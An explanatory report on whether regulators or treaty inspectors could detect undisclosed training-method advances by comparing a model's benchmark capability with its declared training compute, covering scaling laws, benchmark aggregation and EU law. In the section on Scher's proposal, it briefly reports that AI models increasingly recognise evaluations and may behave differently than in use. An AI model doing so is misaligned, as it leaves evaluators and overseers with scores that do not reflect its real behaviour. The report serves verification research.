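# Detecting Hidden Algorithmic Advances from AI Capability That Exceeds Declared Training Compute

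## The proposed test and the terms it uses

Training an AI model means running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips. That number is called training compute, and it is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Governments are interested in training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning a company's trade secrets. The European Union already requires developers to document it, and a group of researchers has drafted an international agreement that would cap it.

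Two companies can train models with the same amount of compute and get very different results if one has better training methods or data, so even an accurate declaration of compute can conceal an advance. Some researchers propose to detect such advances by testing the finished model, estimating how well a model trained with that much compute should perform, and asking questions if it performs much better. This is a form of verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules.

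Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 10^24 FLOP. Evaluators test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and it performs about as well as known models that needed 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much.

### From a declared figure to a compute multiplier

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations required to train a model. It is a total and should not be confused with a chip's speed. An Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate the company in the example needed some 5,300 of these chips for a week, and the developers of the better-resourced models needed 53,000. (Real training runs need more, since chips rarely work at their rated speed.)

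A declaration also needs a rule about which training compute to count. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. It accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now rely much more on later stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because scaling research is based on it. A recital of the Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Either rule can work for the test, so long as evaluators apply the same one to the declared model and the models they compare it with.

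Those comparison models, whose training compute the evaluators know, are the reference models. The evaluators use them to fit a scaling relation, a rule that predicts a model's performance from its training compute. The best-established scaling relations predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses text it has not seen, which falls smoothly as compute rises. Performance on actual tasks is less predictable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. This is a good reason to combine many benchmarks into one capability score before comparing models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that capability on such a score appears to grow linearly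 with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points.

In an invented example, the reference models score 40 at 10^23 FLOP, 50 at 10^24 and 60 at 10^25. The company declares 10^24 FLOP, so its model's predicted score is 50, but the model scores 60. The residual is the difference, 10 points.

Benchmark points mean little by themselves, so the evaluators convert them into compute. They find that the reference methods would need 10^25 to reach a score of 60, and divide that by the declared 10^24 to get a compute multiplier of 10. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a closely related idea, "effective training compute", which is the raw computation that would give the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. The company's model has a declared raw compute of 10^24 and, measured against the reference methods,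 an effective compute of 10^25.

The conversion is convenient, but it magnifies small errors. If ten points correspond to a factor of ten, then three points correspond to a factor of about two. Overstating a model's score by three points would therefore make an otherwise typical developer appear twice as efficient as everyone else.

The evaluators hope to isolate algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods or data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Such progress happens openly all the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and another estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of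 7.2 on its own. At a factor of three per year, the tenfold gain in the example would take a little over two years of ordinary progress. A multiplier of 10 is therefore not outlandish, and whether it is suspicious depends on what methods the company was supposed to be using.

### Scher's proposal

The treaty version of the proposal comes from *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 ways governments might check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. The catalogue lists it as "Evaluating AI models to detect unexplained capability gains". Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

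An agreement that limits both compute and research is meant to stop AI capabilities from improving. If outside evaluators find that they have improved anyway, someone has made progress on compute, research, or both. Declared compute helps determine which, because a model that improved only as much as its extra (and permitted) compute predicts gives no sign of new methods. Scher does not specify a residual or a multiplier.

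The reason to examine finished models is that algorithmic research can take very little compute. Scher draws on Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which examined the innovations used in two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of them with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a serious research effort would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. But a developer trying to evade the rules could do the research on a small hidden cluster, then use the result in a large training run that is declared and otherwise legal. A gap between declared compute and measured capability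 could then reveal the hidden research.

The first condition is that evaluators have access to the model, so the test cannot detect wholly secret development, such as a state training a model in a secret data centre with no intention of releasing it. The test could work if developers had to hand over models before deployment. It therefore applies mainly to known organisations, which are generally law-abiding and have declared themselves to the authorities.

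Scher adds two difficulties that remain even with full access. The field has no strong basis for predicting what capabilities given inputs will produce, and the residual can't be calculated without a prediction. Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently than it does in use, in which case its score doesn't measure how it behaves in use. Scher concludes that measured performance "cannot provide definitive evidence, only indicate a need for further investigation".

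Scher sorts the mechanisms in each group of the catalogue by priority, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits. This test ranks eleventh of the twelve for declared high-risk organisations, while AI-assisted review of the organisation's code ranks first and resident auditors second. It probably ranks low because an inspector who can read the training code can look for the new method directly, and has little need to infer its existence from a test score. Still, Scher left the least promising ideas out of the catalogue, and sees a use for this one where authorities have little view into AI development, for instance because governments lack the political will for more intrusive measures. The test is best treated as a fallback where inspection is weak, though it could also be an inexpensive addition to a strong inspection regime.

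### A fixed baseline and a moving one

The catalogue uses the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues in 2025 as its framework. No government has adopted it, and its drafters say the political will to do so does not exist. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while smaller runs would have no oversight. Further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

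The upper limit is slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models of 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The lower limit is about what sixteen H100s can compute in a week, and sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster an owner could keep outside monitored facilities.

Before starting a run in the monitored band, a developer would have to submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The agreement would also restrict research, including work on training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the compute they need. Some restricted research could continue under monitoring, and some would be prohibited. The drafters think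 the research limits are unavoidable because more efficient training methods would otherwise make the compute cap largely ineffective. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could after two years achieve what would now take 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The draft also provides for evaluations, but for a different purpose. Its technical body could test models from declared runs to learn what capabilities a given number of FLOP now yields, and so whether the thresholds should be lowered. Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may occur even with the research prohibited. The test for hidden advances requires a series of models with inspected compute, approved methods and scores from a single examiner, and these evaluations would supply it. Models from before the agreement would stay in use, so evaluators could also make comparisons with models above the cap.

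Under such a freeze, evaluators fit the scaling relation once, to the methods that existed when the agreement took effect, and the line should then stay where it is. The model in the example, declared exactly at the legal limit, should score 50 in both the first year and the fifth, and a score of 60 in any year would need explaining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, so if a halt really had stopped progress on both, "maybe we could make some solid predictions". With algorithms and data improving as fast as they are now, the same laws cannot forecast precisely what the field will produce.

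Even a freeze would not give a perfectly fixed baseline, because companies hold methods they have never published. Scher guesses that open-source knowledge may trail the frontier by several months. A baseline fitted to public models would therefore make some developers appear to have broken the agreement as soon as it took effect, because of methods they already had. The obvious remedy is to have every developer disclose its existing methods, or at least submit its existing models, at the start. Developers would dislike this, but they would have a reason to do it thoroughly, since any technique they held back would count against them later.

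Without a freeze, the baseline has to be updated as public methods improve, because a developer who follows the literature should beat last year's reference models without any hidden advances. The prediction must therefore include public progress since those models were trained, and the rate of that progress is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of published estimates from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year.

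In the example, suppose the reference models are one year old. If public methods improve threefold a year, an up-to-date developer should show a multiplier of about 3, so the company, with a multiplier of 10, is more than three times as efficient as expected. If they improve sixtyfold a year, an up-to-date developer should show a multiplier of about 60, and the company is far behind. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same score and declaration, depending on which published estimate they believe. More recent reference models narrow the gap between the expected multipliers, but only where their developers have disclosed their compute, and many do not.

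A positive result would also mean something different in a world without research restrictions, where a company that keeps a better algorithm to itself has usually done nothing wrong. Such secrecy is normal commercial practice. Erben and colleagues note that among the developers of reasoning models they discuss, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or compute allocation. A government might still want to know about a large hidden advance, since the advance changes what the next training run could produce, but it would be gathering information rather than catching a violation.

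### What European law already requires

The EU's AI Act already gives regulators some of the data for such a comparison. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it places extra duties on the provider. Erben and colleagues describe two duties to declare, one of which is in Article 52. That article requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to supply the information needed to demonstrate this.

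The second duty, in Article 53, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation whether or not the model crosses the threshold, and to give the relevant parts to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation includes the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. These obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. A regulator can request the declaration itself, but the figures do not have to be made public, so an independent researcher who wants to run the comparison often has to start from an estimate.

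In their European study, Erben and colleagues recommend almost the same test as Scher, but their concern is under-reported compute. They suggest that regulators look for and investigate outliers, meaning models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A provider that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP or slightly more could declare 10^24 and escape the extra duties, and the model would then look remarkably efficient. Erben and colleagues therefore treat an outlier as a sign of unreported compute, whereas someone enforcing a research ban would be inclined to treat it as a sign of a hidden algorithm.

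### One residual, several causes

The main difficulty with the idea is that two explanations fit the example equally well. The company may have a better training algorithm, or it may have trained for ten times as long as it admits. The residual can't distinguish between them because the subtraction uses only a score and a declared number, and neither shows how the gap arose.

Better data is another possibility. It counts as algorithmic progress under the broad definition, and the draft agreement's definition of development methods includes the selection and generation of data. But most people would not say that a company had made a discovery by licensing an excellent archive. Scher acknowledges that improvements in data could be hard to detect, and even hard to define in an agreement.

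How much the ambiguity matters depends on the rules in force. Under the draft agreement, a run that secretly used 10^25 FLOP breaks the cap, and a run that used a newly developed algorithm breaks the research restrictions, so an inspector who cannot tell the two apart still has good grounds for demanding access. Under the EU Act, undeclared compute is a breach but using a new algorithm is not, so a European regulator with the same result does not know whether the developer has broken the rules.

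The residual may also come from measurement error. Scores depend on how much computation a model may use while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing models under the same protocol and over the same broad range of compute budgets, since newer models often reach their higher scores only when the budget is large. If the evaluators give the company's model a larger budget than the reference models, that difference causes part of the residual. Scher and colleagues foresee a related problem, in which someone discovers a new way of prompting that makes an old model do much better on an important test without new training.

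The declared figure can also be wrong even when the developer is honest. Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware they used or from the size of the model and its data, and Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can disagree by up to a factor of two. An error of that size could fully account for a multiplier of 2. In the example, it would leave a factor of five, or seven of the ten points, unexplained.

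## What controlled training experiments show

An inspector can call a score surprising only if compute predicts scores well when the training method stays the same. Researchers can test this by training many models of different sizes with the same method. They can also change one part of the method and measure how much compute the change saves, which gives an idea of how far a hidden advance would raise a score above the prediction.

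### Predicting loss when the method is fixed

The classic formula dates from 2022, when researchers at DeepMind wanted to know how best to spend a given amount of compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted one equation to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so choosing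 N and D also determines the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With the constants from a later correction (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), the formula gives:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Ten times as much compute, split equally between model size and data, would lower the predicted loss to 1.921. That is a reduction of less than 3 per cent, so estimating compute from loss requires knowing the loss very precisely.

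The loss also depends on how a training run divides its compute between model size and data. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used nearly the same compute as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 2.000, which a run balanced like Chinchilla's could reach with about half the compute. An inspector whose reference models all resembled Gopher would have given Chinchilla a multiplier of about two, although Chinchilla's designers had mainly changed the balance between size and data.

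Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of dots on a chart, then refitted the formula and found two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. They had also used a fitting program that stopped before it found the best values, which made the published error bars far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

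Because of these mistakes, an inspector who trusted the original constants would have seen nothing odd about a Chinchilla-sized run with a hidden tenfold advance. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well within the range of the experiments, the original constants (before rounding) and the corrected ones both predict a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla, which is far larger than most of the models in the fit, the original constants predict 1.921 and the corrected ones 1.974. The corrected constants predict 1.921 for ten times Chinchilla's compute, so a Chinchilla-sized run with a tenfold advance would have matched the original prediction.

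More careful forecasts can be much more accurate. Marin, an open language-model project, trained a series of models called Delphi with one recipe and registered a prediction of the largest model's loss before training it. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the notes to one model in the series, the prediction for a run of 10^23 FLOP was based on runs that used 300 times less compute and came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss. If Delphi followed the corrected formula above, an error of 0.2 per cent in loss would correspond to about 10 per cent in compute. With the recipe and data fixed and the loss known, even a multiplier of 1.5 should be detectable.

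The accuracy of a scaling-law extrapolation depends heavily on which training runs are used to fit it. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two designs of the same experiment on Wikipedia text gave values for the coefficient A of 4.26 million and 239. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one. Their errors on the most distant predictions are similar when both are fitted to a full grid of runs, but with a sparser, L-shaped selection the older formula's errors are about six times as large. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026) found a milder problem, a systematic bias in a popular shortcut for choosing model size, and estimated that for Meta's Llama 3 the misallocation was only 6.5 per cent of the training budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*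 (2025) confirms the original advice about balancing model size and data.

An inspector today could not simply reuse the 2022 equation, even with better constants. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out that the equation assumes fresh text is freely available, whereas developers now have more compute than good new text to train on. They repeat their data, paraphrase it, or generate more with other models. The value of these extra tokens diminishes with scale, and the reference runs would have to account for that.

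### From loss to scores

Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any particular task. Benchmarks usually count correct answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time solves about 3 per cent of such problems, and one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves about 35 per cent. As a model steadily improves at the steps, its benchmark score therefore stays almost flat for a long while and then rises steeply. Near the top of a benchmark, large improvements in the model add only a few points.

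Marin also forecasts scores on three benchmarks, using a two-step regression that combines its compute scaling law with one based on observed benchmark results. An outside inspector usually starts with much less information than Marin, which has access to its own losses, data and recipe.

Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens by the same program. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, collect estimates of the floor E that range from 1.68 to 2.01, depending mainly on the dataset. That spread is about six times the improvement from tenfold compute in the Chinchilla example. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a loss figure that a developer reports. Inspectors who had the model's weights could measure its loss on text they chose, but developers often let them only ask questions and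 read answers. Post-training can also change how a model predicts ordinary text. For these reasons, inspectors mostly have to work with scores.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, reports on small models that combine training recipes and datasets from different years. Because the data varied, the experimenters could not compare training losses, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In the largest runs, a recipe called NeoX scored below the older GPT-2 recipe, even though NeoX had the lower loss on held-out text. An inspector who had only the benchmark scores would have ranked the two recipes in the wrong order.

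### Measuring what an innovation saves

To measure an algorithmic gain, researchers train one model with an innovation and one without it, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the same quantity as the compute multiplier in the proposed test, except that here the experimenter knows exactly what differs between the two models. In the common version, called an ablation, the experimenter starts from a complete modern training recipe and removes one part at a time.

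In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested five innovations at two model sizes using nanoGPT, a compact public program for training models like GPT-2. They trained every model for 50,000 steps on the same text. A value below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | Multiplier at about 110 million parameters |
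|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a stable size, and rotary embeddings encode word order. Sanderson and colleagues class both as compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale. Multi-query and sparse attention are less computationally demanding versions of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate words to each other. They clearly hurt the small model but barely hurt the larger one, and Sanderson and colleagues class them as compute-dependent.

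The experiment supports the broad distinction better than the exact numbers. The combined gain of 3.48 fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, even though these innovations are supposed to help at every scale. The runs were also short compared with a full nanoGPT run, which takes about 600,000 steps. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should have produced a multiplier above 1 under Sanderson's own definition.

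FlashAttention changes how a chip moves data but leaves the model's calculations essentially unchanged. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations. A developer who kept such a technique secret could train in a third less time, but the model's performance would still match its declared FLOP, so the residual would be zero.

Inspectors who multiply the published gains of a developer's disclosed techniques can overestimate how much of a residual those techniques explain. Gundlach and colleagues tested four refinements that developers have made to the Transformer since 2017. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the four together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. They attribute the difference to how well the parts of a modern recipe suit one another, which makes removing one more harmful than its absence was in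 an older recipe. An inspector who expected a gain of 3.55 from those disclosures could overlook a further, hidden gain of 2.7.

### Gains that grow with scale

The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from the Transformer itself, which replaced the older LSTM network design in language modelling. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned each design separately. They also trained a "retro" Transformer without the four later refinements.

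The modern and retro Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the refinements helped about as much at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

The multiplier grows with compute because the two curves have different slopes. In the fitted equations, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 per cent of the Transformer's loss above the floor, but only 14 per cent of the LSTM's. These slopes imply that the multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. A single number cannot describe an advance like this, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as a function of compute.

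Gundlach and colleagues find a second scale-dependent gain in the change of balance between model size and training data that produced Chinchilla. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most additional compute on larger models. Following that advice wastes little compute in small runs and progressively more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula without training new models, and they assumed that developers had followed the old advice. They also used the rounded constants that Besiroglu and colleagues had found to fit badly.

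Finally, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the change of balance 3.7, and the remaining innovations 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, they compare the logarithms, and on that measure the first two innovations, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be as low as 20.

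### Whether small experiments can support this

The total of 3,360 is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, and over that distance small changes in slope have a large effect. When they varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM slopes by 25 per cent either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discussed the paper in August 2026 and quotes a total of 21,400 for 2017 to 2025, so the figure also differs between versions and time periods. The claim that the two innovations supply most of the gain is more robust, since it held in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

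Their comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD, a simple method for adjusting a model's parameters, much worse than the more elaborate Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings. Still, poor tuning doesn't easily explain a growing gap, and other estimates are at least compatible with one. Sanderson and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP, based on results in the paper that introduced the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017.

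Later evidence suggests that they may have missed some scale dependence. They credit mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each token, with a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies that estimate factors of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are badly inconsistent, but in both studies the advantage grows with compute.

By contrast, improvements in data may help less as models grow. In the September 2026 experiment, which used up to 10^19 FLOP, better datasets from 2019 to 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by only 3.7. Together they cut it by about 15, far below the 44 that multiplication would suggest. The experimenters think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute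 it is best not to filter at all. If so, a hidden filtering technique could make a small model look remarkable but do nothing for a large one. The experiment did not test this directly, and Dwarkesh Podcast lists larger runs among the work still to do.

Researchers also disagree about whether discovering scale-dependent advances requires large runs. Tom Davidson, whose work introduced the compute-equivalent gain, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, concedes the point but replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now involve dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. If he is right, the sixteen H100s that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored are too few for much of this work. But Barnett found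 that many innovations took even less computing capacity, so it is risky to rely on that limit to prevent them.

### Consequences for the test

Suppose a company discovers a successor to the Transformer whose advantage grows with compute as quickly as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, and that its compute multiplier is 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP. No inspector would notice, because honest estimates of training compute can differ by more than that. If the pattern held up to the draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the multiplier would be about 40. Finding no hidden advance in a developer's small models is therefore weak evidence about its large ones, and an inspector should test at the largest scale the developer has reached. It would be better still to test several models of different sizes trained with one recipe, because a multiplier that rises steadily with size suggests a different slope rather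 than measurement noise.

The multiplier also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, where the gain is fixed at 2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described non-expert, uses a similar example to argue that published rates of algorithmic progress partly reflect the growing benefit of a single old change in algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also allows that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few such changes.

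An inspector could make the same mistake with a real developer. If the reference models use an older architecture with a shallower slope, a developer who trains a larger model with a newer but approved architecture will show a rising multiplier without discovering anything. The inspector can prevent this by fitting a separate scaling relation for each approved method and comparing the developer with the best of them at the declared compute. This would be expensive because many of those curves would need reference runs near the cap.

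Scale dependence also affects which rules governments should choose. Forethought argues that if most efficiency gains appear only with more compute, a hard cap on training runs would limit capabilities more than a threefold yearly efficiency gain implies, and governments would have less need to police research. If governments instead let training runs keep growing while trying to restrain algorithms, the advances would become easier to find, since a method that cuts compute needs by a factor of 100 is obvious even in a clumsy implementation.

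## What comparisons of released models show

The controlled experiments used models far smaller than the ones governments want to check. Near 10^24 FLOP, an inspector has to work with models that companies have already released, and these differ in age, developer, design and data all at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the most fully worked-out method for comparing them. The method was designed to measure the speed of AI progress, but an inspector can also use its equation to convert a surprising score into a compute multiplier.

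### One score from many benchmarks

The researchers started with 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many pairs of models have few tests in common, and each benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. The researchers therefore estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the results. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. The researchers leave out any model with results on fewer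 than four benchmarks.

The units are arbitrary, and the researchers set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. OpenAI's original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65, so a gain of 0.3 units is a little under a third of the distance between them. The same gain corresponds to roughly a tripling in the length of software task a model can complete, according to a relation the researchers fitted to measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

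The calculation of C does not use training compute or release dates. If it did, the score would already contain some of the relationship that the inspector wants to test.

### From a score to a multiplier

The next step relates capability to compute:

C = k ln F + b

F is the training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b stands for everything else, mainly the quality of the algorithms and data. If two models have the same b, any difference in their capability comes from compute.

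To measure k, the researchers needed groups of models with the same b. They found three, all from Meta: the first Llama family, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each group contains four models that share a training recipe, so their capability plotted against ln F should form a straight line with slope k. Once they know k, the researchers can calculate b for any other model and see how b has risen over time at the frontier.

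| Family | k | Units gained from ten times the compute | Multiplier for an unexplained 0.3 units | Public progress in units per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5.3 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 0.30 |

The equation can convert an unexplained gain in score into a compute multiplier. Suppose a model scores R units more than its declared compute predicts. To match it with compute alone, a developer using the reference method would have to raise ln F by R/k, which takes exp(R/k) times the declared compute. With the average k of 0.168, an unexplained gain of 0.3 units gives a multiplier of exp(0.3/0.168), or about 6.

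The multiplier depends heavily on the slope k. When compute adds less capability, the same capability gain corresponds to a larger increase in compute, so 0.3 units could mean a factor of 4.5 or 12. The researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 has such a low slope, and they trust it less than the other two. All three slopes also come from only twelve models, all made by Meta. An inspector who applied them to another developer would be assuming that its models respond to compute as Meta's do.

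An alternative, fitting one line through every model with a known training compute, overstates k. Developers increased their compute and improved their methods in the same years, so the estimate includes some of the gains from better methods. The fit gives a k of 0.22, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.19 to 0.24. With this k, an unexplained 0.3 units would imply a multiplier of only 3.9. An inspector who used it would therefore understate hidden advances, and the narrow interval would make the estimate look precise.

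The main analysis also excludes distilled models. A distilled model learns from the outputs of another model, and its own training compute does not include the compute used to train that teacher. The exclusion is hard to apply because developers often do not disclose distillation, and the researchers suspect that even some frontier models, such as OpenAI's o3, may have learned partly from others. Including the known distilled models makes little difference to the average. It adds one family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and changes k to 0.1625. This is reassuring about k, but it is weak evidence about how far distillation could raise a particular model's score.

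### Making the prediction depend on the date

Public progress since the reference models appeared shows up in the equation as a rise in b, which the researchers put at about 0.3 units a year at the frontier, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. An inspector can add this to the prediction:

predicted C = C_ref + k ln(F/F_ref) + g × (years since the reference model)

Here C_ref and F_ref are the reference model's capability and compute, F is the declared compute, and g is the yearly allowance for public progress.

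Suppose a reference model scores 1.6 with 10^24 FLOP, and a year later a company declares the same compute for a model that scores 2.2. If we don't allow for public progress, all 0.6 units are unexplained and the multiplier is 36. Allowing for 0.3 units of progress reduces the multiplier to 6. But if public progress were only 0.1 units a year, the multiplier would be 20, and if it were 0.5, the multiplier would be 1.8, which is small enough to dismiss as an error in the compute figures.

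The errors partly cancel if the inspector takes k and g from the same family. Llama 2 gives a slope of 0.20 and an allowance of 0.26, which leaves a residual of 0.34 and a multiplier of 5.5. Llama 3.1 gives a slope of 0.12 and an allowance of 0.40, which leaves a residual of 0.20 and a multiplier of 5.3. The multipliers are similar because the researchers calculate progress by subtracting the part that k attributes to compute from the frontier's total gain, so a smaller k attributes more of the gain to progress. The company in the example has kept pace with the frontier, which gains about 0.55 units a year, without adding compute. Its multiplier is therefore close to the factor by which frontier developers increased their compute that year, whatever k is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about five times a year for the most compute-intensive models.

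The cancellation does not help with a model that beats the trend. If the company's model had scored 2.5, comparing it with Llama 2 would give a multiplier of about 25, while comparing it with Llama 3.1 would give about 65. Either figure would justify an inspection, but they would lead to very different conclusions about what the company had found.

The researchers also measured progress at fixed compute directly, which is closer to what an inspector enforcing a cap would want to know. They grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a chosen level, then tracked the best scores over time. The median gain across all levels was 0.4 units a year. Around 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft agreement, it was 0.3. This matches the main estimate, but each figure near that level is based on only four to seven models. At other levels, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

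Release dates are an imperfect guide to the age of a method. If a company holds back a finished model for six months, the formula adds 0.15 units to the model's allowance, which reduces its multiplier by a factor of 2.4. Inspectors would do better to use the date when training began, if the developer has to declare it.

### How fast public methods improve

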